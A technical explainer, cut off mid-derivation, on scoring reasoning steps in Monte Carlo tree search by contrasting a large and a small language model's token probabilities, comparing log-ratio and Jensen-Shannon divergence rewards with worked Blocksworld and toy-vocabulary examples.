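# Scoring a large language model's reasoning steps by contrast with a smaller model during tree search

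## Why a search over reasoning steps needs a score, and where a second model comes in

A large language model can solve a problem by writing out intermediate steps, and a search program can have it try several possible next steps instead of one. The program then needs to score each unfinished line of reasoning so that it can extend the better ones. Contrastive step scoring does this with a second, smaller model. The program compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the same proposed step and uses the difference as the reward, so there is no need to train a separate reward model. The larger model, which proposes the steps, is called the expert, and the smaller one is called the amateur. Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024) presented the main system of this kind, SC-MCTS*, in *Interpretable Contrastive Monte Carlo Tree Search Reasoning*. They tested it on one family of puzzles, so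 much of the other evidence comes from related methods.

### Steps and chains

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and a sampling rule uses these probabilities to pick the next token. The probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, but programs usually add the logarithms instead. For example, if a step has three tokens with probabilities 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, its probability is 0.36 and its log-probability is −0.22 − 0.11 − 0.69 = −1.02. No token's log-probability is above zero, so longer steps tend to have lower totals simply because they contain more tokens.

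A step is a short sequence of tokens that the search treats as one move, such as a line of a solution or an action in a plan. Ordinary prose often has no clear boundaries between steps, and Gao and colleagues call step-splitting the hardest part of applying this kind of search to new tasks.

Blocksworld, an old planning puzzle, avoids the difficulty because each action is a step. A hand rearranges coloured blocks on a table until they match a goal. It can pick up a block from the table, unstack one from another block, put the block it holds on the table, or stack it on another block. It holds one block at a time and can only lift or stack onto a block that is clear, with nothing on top.

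Three blocks, red, orange and blue, are on a table, and the goal is to have red on blue and orange on red. The model can do this in four moves by picking up red, stacking it on blue, picking up orange and stacking it on red. But it might start by picking up orange and stacking it on red. Both moves are legal, and the second meets half the goal. However, red cannot go onto blue until orange comes off again, so the shortest complete plan with this opening takes eight moves. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes a failure of this type, in which a single chain of steps met one goal first and so blocked the other.

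A model that writes one chain may still recover from a bad opening. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), errors placed early in a chain carried through to the answer in 33.5% of cases, against 22.5% for errors placed late. In the other cases, the models bypassed or corrected them. The paper attributes more of the variation to the difficulty of the task than to the position of the error. Models recovered less often in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, by Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025). They took a correct solution to a competition mathematics problem, changed its answer by 1 or 10, and gave it back to the model as its own first step. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for another of similar size. The test is severe because the altered opening is a nearly finished argument for a wrong answer, but it shows how poorly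 these models recovered from a bad start. A search gives them another way to recover because it keeps alternatives to the first step available.

Blocksworld no longer tests the strongest models at the sizes most search papers use. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, note that a common benchmark stops at 5 blocks and 16-step plans. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 new tasks, which had up to 477 blocks, without outside search. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, found that Gemini 3 Pro could produce the shortest possible plan for some puzzles with over 100 goal blocks. Small puzzles are still good teaching examples because a program can check every move and show exactly where a score went wrong.

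### Monte Carlo tree search on a three-node tree

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) began in computer Go (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*). Hao and colleagues brought it to language-model reasoning with an early system called RAP (Reasoning via Planning). In RAP, the same language model proposes actions and predicts the state that follows each one. Each node of the tree is a state, such as an arrangement of blocks, and each edge is an action. The search repeats four phases until its budget runs out.

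*Selection* starts at the root and moves down the tree to a node that has no children yet. On the first iteration, the root, with all three blocks on the table, is the only node, so selection stops there.

*Expansion* adds children to that node. The model samples some next steps, say "pick up orange" and "pick up red", and predicts the state after each. The tree now has three nodes.

*Simulation* plays forward from one child node, classically with random moves. At each state, RAP samples a few candidate actions and takes the one with the highest immediate reward, until it reaches the goal or a depth limit. If the reward is the model's probability for each action, and "orange" has the higher probability, the simulation follows the orange branch, stacks orange on red, and may well hit the depth limit with the goal half met.

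*Back-propagation* passes the rewards from that path back up the tree and updates the value of each action along it.

On later iterations, selection has to choose between the two branches. RAP uses a rule known as UCT, for upper confidence bounds applied to trees. It computes a total for each action $a$ available at the current node and takes the action with the highest total:

$$U(a) = Q(a) + w\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_a}}$$

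Here $U(a)$ is the total for action $a$, and $Q(a)$ is the future reward of taking that action, estimated from the rewards that earlier iterations sent back. The count $n$ is the number of visits to the current node, and $n_a$ is the number of visits to the child that $a$ leads to. The weight $w$ scales the second term, a bonus for rarely visited branches that shrinks as a child collects visits. A child with no visits would make the formula divide by zero, so RAP gives unvisited actions a provisional value from a step score that takes little compute.

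Suppose the root has been visited eight times, six times through "pick up orange", with an average reward of 0.6, and twice through "pick up red", with an average of 0.5. With $w = 1$, orange gets 0.60 + 0.59 = 1.19 and red gets 0.50 + 1.02 = 1.52, so the search selects red next. With $w = 0.1$, the totals are 0.66 and 0.60, so it selects orange. The right weight therefore depends on the scale of the rewards and has to be set again for each new score.

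On Blocksworld puzzles that need two, four and six moves, LLaMA-33B solved 17%, 2% and none when it wrote a single chain. With RAP and 20 iterations, it solved 100%, 88% and 42%. Search accounts for only part of this gain, because RAP also tracks the state and gives the model only legal moves, while a model writing a single chain has to work out both itself. In *PlanU* (2025), which tested three newer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, RAP again beat a single chain, as did Tree of Thoughts, a simpler tree search that did worse than RAP.

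### Why a reward at the end guides search poorly

The simplest reward would be 1 for a plan that reaches the goal and 0 for anything else. A simulation might pick up red, stack it on blue, pick up orange and then put orange back on the table, where it hits the depth limit. The first three moves are right, but they get a reward of 0 too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the credit-assignment problem: when a long solution fails, the final reward doesn't show which step caused the failure.

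In UCT, every $Q$ is therefore zero until some simulation succeeds, and only the visit bonus separates the branches, so the search spreads its visits about evenly. Such a search is unlikely to find a solution when the tree is large and the budget small. Hao and colleagues count up to $5^6$, or 15,625, move sequences in a six-move Blocksworld puzzle, and RAP had 20 iterations. When they removed every reward from RAP in a Blocksworld ablation, the success rate was 2%, against 88% with the rewards used in the main experiments.

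*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) proves a related result for reinforcement learning on a simplified reasoning tree with $H$ levels and a single correct path. With a reward only at the end, the number of samples needed to learn a near-optimal policy grows at least in proportion to $2^H/H$. With the paper's step-level reward, it grows at most in proportion to $H \log (H/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error. The theorem is about training, which unlike search changes the model's parameters, but the number of possible paths grows exponentially with depth in both. With two choices at each of 12 steps and one correct path, a random simulation has a 1 in 4,096 chance of success.

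Scoring partial solutions early can also save the work of finishing weak ones. Liao and colleagues sampled 64 openings of 512 tokens each for every problem, scored them with a trained reward model, and had the reasoning model finish only the most promising. Across four models and four mathematics and science benchmarks, this maintained accuracy while reducing inference compute by up to 70%.

### What the usual step scores cost

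RAP needs a score for each step but, as *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) notes, does not depend on a particular way of producing it. Designers have mostly taken the score from the following sources.

One way to score a state is with a task-specific checker. In Blocksworld, a program can count how many goal conditions the state meets. This takes almost no compute, but somebody has to write the program for each task, and many tasks have no such test for partial solutions. Gao and colleagues left Blocksworld's built-in checker out of their reward for that reason. The count can also give a good move and a bad move the same score. In the three-block puzzle, stacking orange on red and stacking red on blue each meet one of the two goal conditions, but red on blue is on the shortest path, while orange on red has to be undone. RAP had a 21% success rate when it used only this type of reward.

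A **process reward model** is trained to score intermediate steps. It is expensive mainly because of its training data. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) identifies getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge, and *GraphPO* (2026) adds that these models transfer poorly across domains. They also use compute during the search. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that an accurate but compute-heavy evaluator leaves less compute for searching deeper, and suggests using roughly 20–30% of inference compute for evaluation.

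A **rollout** is a sampled completion of an unfinished solution. Usually, a model completes the solution N times, and the step's score is the fraction of completions that reach the reference answer. This works for labelling training data, but at test time there is no reference answer, so the search has to use a checker or a vote among the completions instead. The number of completions also grows quickly. Scoring three candidates at each of six successive steps, with eight completions per candidate, takes 144 completions. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) gives this computational burden as a reason to look for a signal that needs less compute. The scores are also noisy. They depend on which model completes the solution, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds that they can overrate a step when the model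 later corrects its own mistake.

A search can score a step by the model's own confidence in it. The step's log-probability takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes it while writing. A variant asks the model whether the step is correct and uses the probability of "Yes". On Blocksworld, Hao and colleagues got 46% success from log-probability alone and 14% from the yes-or-no question alone. Combining log-probability with the count of goal conditions gave 88%, and using all three rewards gave 91%. Confidence is therefore informative, but they found it less reliable when the goal was still many moves away, which is where a search most needs help. On 300 grade-school mathematics problems, adding log-probability to another reward lowered accuracy from 44.7% to 42.3% after ten iterations. That difference is only about seven problems, too few to show that log-probability hurts,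 but the result gives no evidence that it helps.

Using the model's confidence as the score has a weakness, because the same model proposes the step and scores it. If the correct step is "pick up red" but the expert assigns it 0.3 and assigns 0.6 to "pick up orange", a score based on those probabilities repeats the error the search was meant to catch.

Contrastive scoring runs a smaller model over the same step and uses the difference between the two models as the score. It needs no checker, labels or completions, and a pass through a model with a billion parameters adds little computation to running one with 70 billion. Gao and colleagues took the idea from contrastive decoding, which generates text by favouring tokens that the larger model rates higher than the smaller one does. That method steers away from the smaller model's preferences, but a score could also follow them, as in weak-to-strong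 generalization, where a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor and ends up better than it. Suppose the smaller model assigns 0.8 to "pick up orange", which is the wrong step, and 0.1 to "pick up red". A score that steers away from the smaller model favours red, because the larger model rates it three times as likely as the smaller one does. A score that follows the smaller model favours orange, and the search takes the wrong step because both models rate it highly.

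## Computing the contrast from the two models' probabilities

At each token of a reasoning step, both models produce a probability distribution over the vocabulary. A contrast score reduces these pairs of distributions to one number. Contrastive decoding compares the probabilities that the two models give to the chosen token, while SC-MCTS* measures how far apart the full distributions are. The two calculations can rank the same steps differently, and the SC-MCTS* measure cannot distinguish between some steps.

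### The contrastive decoding objective

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, wanted to improve open-ended writing. A language model that always takes the most probable continuation tends to repeat itself, while one that samples freely tends to drift off topic. Their method looks for the continuation $x$ of a prompt $c$ that maximizes

$$\log p_e(x \mid c) - \log p_a(x \mid c)$$

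where $p_e$ is the expert's probability and $p_a$ the amateur's. The difference is positive when the expert finds the text more likely than the amateur does.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C. The expert gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the amateur gives them 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. The log-ratio is ln(0.70/0.30) = +0.85 for A, ln(0.25/0.65) = −0.96 for B, and zero for C.

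The contrast relies on large and small models sharing faults, such as repetition, that are worse in small models. When Li and colleagues had GPT-2 XL always take its most probable token, 71% of its 4-grams (runs of four tokens) were repeats, compared with 40% for GPT-3 Davinci, a much larger model. Subtracting the amateur's log-probability lowers the score of text that both models predict easily, relative to text that only the larger model predicts well. In one of their examples, the expert puts much of its probability on "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which have already appeared, and only 0.1 on "1961", the correct continuation, but the log-ratio strongly favours "1961".

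They also measured this on Wikipedia text. Under the expert, the average log-probability per token was −0.79 for repetitive text, −2.93 for sampled text and −3.20 for human-written text, so ranking by probability alone puts the worst text first. The average log-ratios were 0.21, 0.59 and 0.62, which rank the three correctly, although sampled and human text are only 0.03 apart.

The rationale is weaker for tasks where a model's most probable output is already good. In summarization, which is one such task, Li and colleagues got lower-scoring summaries when they subtracted a small summarization model's log-probabilities from the expert's than when they used the expert's alone. Reasoning is closer to summarization than to storytelling because it has a right answer, as summarization more or less does, so success in storytelling is weak evidence that the contrast works for reasoning steps.

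### The plausibility constraint

A token's log-ratio can be high even when both models give it a tiny probability. In the "1961" example, the expert gives the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ and the amateur gives it $8 \times 10^{-14}$. Its log-ratio is 10.6, the highest of any token. The log-ratio can also be too low for a good token that both models predict easily. The tokenizer splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99. Its log-ratio is only 0.0006, below that of some bad continuations.

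Li and colleagues deal with both errors by restricting the candidates before computing any contrast. A token $v$ stays in only if

$$p_e(v) \ge \alpha \max_w p_e(w)$$

so the cutoff is a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the probability of the expert's favourite token. Every other token gets a score of minus infinity. They use $\alpha = 0.1$. In the three-token example the cutoff is 0.07, so A and B stay and C goes. "NetMessage" falls far below any such cutoff. After "unic", the constraint leaves "orn" as the only candidate, and its low log-ratio no longer matters. Without the constraint the method collapsed. On MAUVE, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely generated text resembles human text, GPT-2 XL's score fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

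The constraint matters more when the contrast is stronger. A model first computes a raw score, or logit, for each token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Li and colleagues divide the amateur's logits by a temperature, and a temperature below 1 makes its distribution more peaked. At 0.5, which they used for GPT-2, the amateur's probabilities in the example become 0.17, 0.82 and 0.005. The log-ratio of C rises from zero to +2.33, above A's +1.39, although the expert still gives C a probability of only 0.05. That is below the cutoff of 0.07, so C is excluded and A has the highest remaining score.

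### Weighting the amateur

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the amateur's temperature with a weight $\beta$. For each token that passes the constraint, they compute

$$s(v) = (1+\beta)\,z_e(v) - \beta\,z_a(v)$$

where $z_e$ and $z_a$ are the logits of the expert and the amateur. After softmax, the probability of a token is proportional to $p_e\,(p_e/p_a)^{\beta}$. With $\beta = 0$ this is the expert alone, and as $\beta$ grows the ranking approaches that of the plain log-ratio. With $\beta = 0.5$, A gets 0.87 and B gets 0.13 in the example. The constraint on its own, with no contrast, would have given 0.74 and 0.26.

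Most of the experiments used 0.5, including those that showed gains on several reasoning benchmarks. Giving the two models equal weight, as the plain log-ratio does, worked less well. That finding is about choosing single tokens, but it is a reason to be careful with a step score that doesn't include the expert's own probability as a separate term.

Names and notation vary between papers. *Speculative Contrastive Decoding* (2023) calls the 2022 version "original" and the weighted one "improved". *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, defines contrastive decoding by the weighted version and writes the weight as $\alpha$, the letter that others use for the cutoff. Gao and colleagues' summary of the method multiplies the expert's term by $(1+\beta)$ but omits $\beta$ from the amateur's term. At $\beta = 0.5$, this gives the amateur's term twice the weight that O'Brien and Lewis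 intended. The error does not affect the SC-MCTS* reward, which uses a different formula, but it would affect code that copied the formula from the summary.

### From one token to a whole step

Contrastive decoding has to find a good continuation among an enormous number of possible ones. Li and colleagues call this intractable for whole sequences, so they score and choose tokens one at a time. Tree search is easier because the expert has already generated a few candidate steps, and the program only needs to evaluate each one. To do so, it runs each model once over the problem, the path so far and the candidate.

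For a step with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the log-ratio score is

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\log p_e(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \log p_a(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right]$$

Here $x_{<i}$ is everything before token $i$, including the problem and the earlier steps. Dividing $L$ by $n$ gives the mean log-ratio per token. Summed over the step, the weighted version of contrastive decoding equals the expert's log-probability for the step plus $\beta L$. A search that adds a log-probability reward to a log-ratio reward is therefore using the weighted version, and the relative size of the two rewards acts as $\beta$.

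SC-MCTS* uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) instead. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ with average $m = (p+q)/2$,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{m(v)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{m(v)}$$

The sums run over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, when they have no token in common. That value is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms the maximum is 1. The score of a step is the mean over its positions:

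$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{JSD}\big(p_e(\cdot \mid x_{<i}),\; p_a(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)$$

The log-ratio $L$ uses two numbers per position, the probabilities that the two models assign to the step's token there. $J$ uses both models' full distributions, as the dots indicate, and a program may be unable to get these through an interface that returns only a few probabilities.

The order of averaging and computing the divergence also matters. *EvalQReason* (2026), which compares successive steps written by a single model, averages the token distributions within each step before computing a divergence. Applied to two models, this could hide differences between them. Suppose the expert and amateur have the distributions from the three-token example at one position and swap them at the next. Both models' average distributions are then 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, so the divergence is zero.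 Computing the JSD at each position and then averaging gives 0.087.

### Why SC-MCTS* uses the JSD

Gao and colleagues report that the difference in logits, aggregated over a sequence, gave a less stable reward than the JSD. They suspect, plausibly, that this is because a logit difference has no upper or lower limit, and say that using it would need extra care and more tuning.

The reward may also have been unstable because it was computed from raw logits rather than log-probabilities. Adding 5 to every one of the expert's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged but adds 5 per token to the summed logit difference. Contrastive decoding can ignore this shift because it compares tokens at one position, where the shift is the same for all of them. A step score sums over many positions, and the shift can differ at each, so part of the instability may have been unrelated to how the models rate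 the step. Converting logits to log-probabilities before subtracting removes the shift, so that version is worth testing before giving up on the log-ratio.

### Where the JSD cannot rank steps

In the three-token example, the average of the two distributions is 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and the JSD is 0.087 nats.

| Token chosen | Expert | Amateur | Log-ratio | JSD at this position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
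| A | 0.70 | 0.30 | +0.85 | 0.087 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.65 | −0.96 | 0.087 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.087 |

The JSD is the same whichever token the step contains, because it compares the two models' distributions before a token is chosen. If A, B and C were three one-token steps from the same node, they would all get the same reward. The JSD also stays at 0.087 if the two models swap roles, whereas every log-ratio changes sign. A high JSD shows that the models differ, but not which one assigns the step a higher probability.

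Longer steps can get different JSD scores, but only from the positions after the first word that differs. For example, "pick up the orange block" and "pick up the red block" share their first three words, so the JSD is the same for both up to and including the position of the colour word, where the choice between them is made. The scores can differ only at "block" and the end of the line, which are probably easy for both models to predict.

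If A and B are each followed by one more token, the JSD at the second position might be 0.01 after A and 0.05 after B. The mean JSD is then 0.049 for the step that starts with A and 0.069 for the step that starts with B. A search that rewards divergence therefore prefers B, even though the expert assigns B a probability of only 0.25 and the amateur assigns it 0.65. If the extra token has about the same probability under both models, the log-ratio stays near +0.85 for the step that starts with A and −0.96 for the step that starts with B.

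In a deeper search, sibling steps can still end up with different values, because back-propagation also passes up the scores of the steps below them. Those scores have the same limitation at each branching point. Adding the JSD reward improved accuracy in the Blocksworld tests of SC-MCTS*, so the measure seems to carry some useful information, but that information is unlikely to come from comparing how the two models rate the deciding word.

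### Outliers in the log-ratio

The log-ratio shows which model gives a step the higher probability, but a single token can dominate it. A token with a probability of 0.01 under the expert and 0.000001 under the amateur adds ln(10,000) = 9.2 to the sum. If the other nine tokens in the step add nothing, the step still scores higher than one in which all ten tokens are more probable under the expert and add 0.3 each, for a sum of 3.0. Averaging over tokens doesn't change the ranking, since the means are 0.92 and 0.30. Gao and colleagues chose a bounded measure, the JSD, which limits the effect of such a token. It adds only about 0.0035 nats to the JSD at its position.

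The plausibility constraint removes this outlier in most cases. If the expert's most likely token has a probability of 0.6, the cutoff with $\alpha = 0.1$ is 0.06, and a token at 0.01 fails. It passes only if the expert gives no token a probability above 0.1. When a token fails, a search program should discard the whole step instead of passing a reward of minus infinity up the tree, which would make the average of every node above it minus infinity. Skipping only the token would be milder, but the step would then keep a good score despite containing a token that the expert rates as implausible.

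*From Tokens to Steps* (2026) uses a related check that needs only one model, rating each step by the lowest log-probability of any token in it. A step whose least likely token has probability 0.01 scores −4.6, even if all its other tokens are highly likely. A search could use this score to filter out weak steps, then rank the rest by the log-ratio.

Neither check limits the log-ratio itself. A token with probability 0.5 under the expert and 0.000001 under the amateur passes the constraint and adds 13.1. It may be a name or fact that only the larger model has learned, which would justify a high score, but it will still outweigh the rest of the step. The constraint also removes nothing under greedy sampling, because the expert's most probable token always passes. Gao and colleagues report using greedy sampling, so the constraint would probably have done little to reduce the instability they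 saw. Capping each token's log-ratio, say at 3 in either direction, would address both problems but would add another setting to tune.

### Sum or mean

Candidate steps often differ in length, and a sum of log-ratios tends to favour longer ones because the expected log-ratio is never negative when the expert samples a token from its own distribution. In the three-token example, it is 0.70 × 0.85 − 0.25 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0, or about 0.35. At that rate, a ten-token step would score 3.5 on average and a five-token step 1.8, regardless of quality. A sum of plain log-probabilities tends to favour shorter steps.

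Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *MITS* with a similar log-ratio score that uses only one model. The score is the log-probability the model gives a step when it sees the question, minus the log-probability it gives the same step when it doesn't. Most steps scored above zero, so longer chains got higher totals. Dividing the total by the number of steps raised accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several facts to answer, from 65.9% to 68.5% with one small model and from 63.3% to 66.7% with another. O'Brien and Lewis also adjust for length when they use a contrastive score to rank whole answers to multiple-choice questions.

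The mean also has a bias, though a smaller one. Suppose one word in a step adds 0.85 and the others add nothing. The mean is 0.17 if the step has five tokens and 0.085 if it has ten. "Stack the orange block on top of the red block" would then score half as much as "pick up the red block" only because it takes more words to describe. Given the results from MITS, the mean is the safer default for lines of free text. The sum may be fairer when every action follows a template, so both are worth trying there.

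It is unclear whether the SC-MCTS* formula computes a sum or an average. Gao and colleagues describe an average over the action, but the printed sum runs from the first token after the prefix up to $n$, and the formula then divides by $n$. For the sum to make sense, $n$ has to be the position of the last token in the whole text, so the divisor also counts the prefix. With a prefix of 900 tokens and a step of 10, the divisor is 910, and ten positions at 0.087 each give 0.00096 instead of 0.087. Sibling steps of 8 and 10 tokens have nearly equal divisors, 908 and 910, so the formula as printed is in effect a scaled-down sum that favours longer steps. SC-MCTS* later rescales its rewards by their mean and standard deviation, which corrects the scale but not the preference for longer steps. The code may well divide by the length of the step instead, which anyone reproducing the results would need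 to check.

### Models with different vocabularies

Everything so far assumes both models split text into the same tokens. Gao and colleagues ensure this by taking the expert and the amateur from the Llama 3 family. Models from different developers usually have different vocabularies, in which case the two scores behave very differently.

The log-ratio still works when the two models use different tokenizers, because both can assign a probability to the same text. The program adds up the log-probabilities of the step's tokens under each model, using that model's own tokenizer, and subtracts the amateur's total from the expert's. If the expert's total is −2.0 and the amateur's is −2.8, the log-ratio is +0.8.

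Averaging log-probabilities per token can change the sign of the contrast when the two models use different tokenizers. Suppose the expert's tokenizer splits that step into 5 tokens and the amateur's splits it into 8. The averages per token are −0.40 and −0.35, so their difference is −0.05, and the step wrongly appears more probable under the amateur. The program should instead subtract the totals and then divide by a length that is the same for both models, such as the number of characters. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a unit of this kind, bits per character, to compare predictions of tokens with predictions of characters.

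They also describe a problem at the start of a step. When a prompt ends in "Hello wor", OLMo2-1B, a small open model, gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005 as the next token. After "Hello" alone, it gives " world" a probability of 0.03. Its tokenizer always treats " world" as one token, so the model was never trained on the word split in that place. If a step boundary splits one model's token in this way, the log-ratio can be off by about 4, which is more than the total of 3 from the ten tokens above. Starting each step on a new line usually avoids this, provided that both tokenizers put a token boundary there.

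A tokenizer may also change the text before splitting it. *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies* (2025) describes speeding up generation by having a small model draft tokens for a large one to check. It passes plain text between the models when their vocabularies differ, and warns that different normalization rules can cause a mismatch between what one model wrote and what the other reads. A quick test is to encode and decode a step with each tokenizer and compare the results.

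The JSD has no such simple fix. Position 4 may fall in the middle of a word for one model and at the end of it for the other, and many tokens exist in only one of the vocabularies. Hayase and colleagues get around this by converting each model into one that predicts the next byte, the small unit computers use to store text. Their program lists the token sequences that could produce the text so far, groups them by the byte that comes next, and adds up the probabilities in each group. The conversion reduces accuracy only slightly. OLMo2-1B needed 0.85 bits per character before the conversion and 0.87 after. All converted models share one small vocabulary, so a program could compute a JSD at every byte, although Hayase and colleagues use the method to generate text, not to score steps.

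The drawback of working in bytes is that it takes more predictions. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) gives the example of tokens that average four bytes, which means four predictions instead of one. It mentions that predicting the largest set of tokens shared by all the vocabularies would be faster, but uses bytes because they are easier to work with. For most searches, choosing an amateur with the expert's vocabulary or using the log-ratio will be simpler.

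## Deciding whether disagreement should raise or lower a step's score

Contrastive decoding raises a token's score when the smaller "amateur" model gives it a low probability. Researchers who use a second model to catch mistakes instead treat a low probability under that model as a warning. Anyone designing a search that contrasts two models has to choose whether disagreement raises or lowers a step's score, and the wrong choice would steer the search towards the steps most likely to be mistaken.

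The two approaches use the same quantity. A step's perplexity under a model is the exponential of its negative mean log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 4 means that the tokens had a typical probability of 1 in 4. If $P_e$ and $P_a$ are the step's perplexities under the expert and the amateur, the mean log-ratio per token is

$$\ln P_a - \ln P_e$$

Suppose two steps each have a perplexity of 1.2 under the expert, while the amateur's perplexity is 4 for the first and 1.5 for the second. The logs of the amateur-to-expert perplexity ratios are 1.20 and 0.22, so a contrastive score ranks the first step higher. An error detector that relies on the amateur's perplexity would flag the first step and pass the second.

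### A second model's surprise as a sign of error

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tests how well low probabilities from a second model predict a first model's mistakes. The first model, the generator, answers a question. The second, the verifier, processes the question and answer in a single pass without generating any text. In one example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942 instead of 1941, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability.

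They compute two signals from the verifier's probabilities $p_v$. For a question $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, cross-model perplexity is

$$\mathrm{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

and cross-model entropy is

$$\mathrm{CME} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w} p_v(w \mid x, y_{<t})\log p_v(w \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $w$ runs over the vocabulary. CMP is high when the verifier finds the answer's tokens unlikely. CME is high when the verifier spreads its probability over many tokens.

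In the earlier three-token example, the amateur gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. If it verifies a one-token answer, CMP is 3.3 for A, 1.5 for B and 20 for C. CMP therefore rates A as riskier than B, whereas the log-ratio ranks A first. CME is 0.79 nats for all three because, like the JSD, it doesn't depend on which token is the answer.

Gorbett and Jana used seven models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. They measured each signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The table shows averages over 14 or 15 pairs of models.

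| Benchmark | CMP | CME | Generator's own entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice, 57 subjects) | 0.727 | 0.625 | 0.595 |
| TriviaQA, with a passage to read | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.732 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 0.750 | 0.738 | 0.779 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.584 |

CMP did best on MMLU, where generators often made confident errors that their own entropy didn't reveal. GSM8K is the closest of the four benchmarks to a search over reasoning steps, and CMP was weaker there, scoring between 0.50 and 0.74 depending on the generator-verifier pair. The four lowest scores came from a 270-million-parameter generator that solved only 5% of the problems, which left the verifier few right answers to distinguish from wrong ones. Without that generator, the average is 0.66. These tests also score whole solutions, so they don't show whether the verifier's surprisal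 rises at the step containing the mistake.

The main limitation of Gorbett and Jana's evidence for contrastive step scoring is that, as they note, they did not test a verifier less accurate than the generator. On MMLU, pairs of similar size from different families did as well as pairs with a much stronger verifier. On TriviaQA with a passage, a larger accuracy gap helped, and CMP fell to 0.42 for one pair with almost equal accuracy. In that pair, the verifier assigned low probability to right answers slightly more often than to wrong ones. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, also used models of similar size (7 to 9 billion parameters). They found more disagreement between models on wrong answers than on right ones when a model kept giving the same answer and its own consistency therefore did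 not reveal errors.

In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) used a weaker model to judge a stronger one. They predicted GPT-4's errors on 12 sets of questions from the confidence of Llama 2 70B, whose accuracy was about 59% against GPT-4's 74%. The AUROC was 0.66, about the same as for GPT-4's own stated confidence, and a mixture of the two models' confidences reached 0.70. But they used Llama 2's confidence in its own answer, regardless of what GPT-4 had answered. They suggest that this works because Llama 2 can recognize a hard question even when it can't answer it. Recognizing hard questions would be little help in choosing between sibling steps, which all start from the same state of the same problem.

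### Why agreement is usually safer

Disagreement can justify either raising or lowering a step's score, as a small calculation shows. Suppose each step offers two options, one of them correct. The expert chooses correctly 80% of the time and the amateur 60%, and their errors are independent.

| | Amateur right | Amateur wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Expert wrong | 0.12 | 0.08 |

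The models disagree in 44% of cases, and the expert is right in 73% of those (0.32/0.44), so the search should follow the expert when they disagree. The log-ratio does this because it favours the option that the expert rates higher than the amateur does.

When the models agree, the expert is right 86% of the time (0.48/0.56). This matters because a tree search also compares rewards from different states. Suppose one branch contains a step to which both models give a probability of 0.9, and another contains a step to which the expert gives 0.9 and the amateur gives 0.3. Their log-ratios are 0 and 1.10, so UCT visits the second branch more often, although steps of that kind are right 73% of the time, compared with 86% for the first kind.

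A reward based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is less suitable because it also gives higher scores to branches where the models differ, but can't favour the expert's choice where they disagree.

### The condition for rewarding disagreement

The result can go the other way if the two models make the same mistakes. Every case falls into one of four groups, and the letters stand for their shares of the total:

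- $a$: only the expert is right
- $b$: the expert is wrong and the amateur chooses something else
- $c$: both are right
- $d$: both make the same wrong choice

The expert's accuracy is $a/(a+b)$ when the models disagree and $c/(c+d)$ when they agree. Disagreement marks better steps if

$$\frac{a}{a+b} > \frac{c}{c+d}$$

Multiplying out gives $ac + ad > ac + bc$, which simplifies to

$$ad > bc$$

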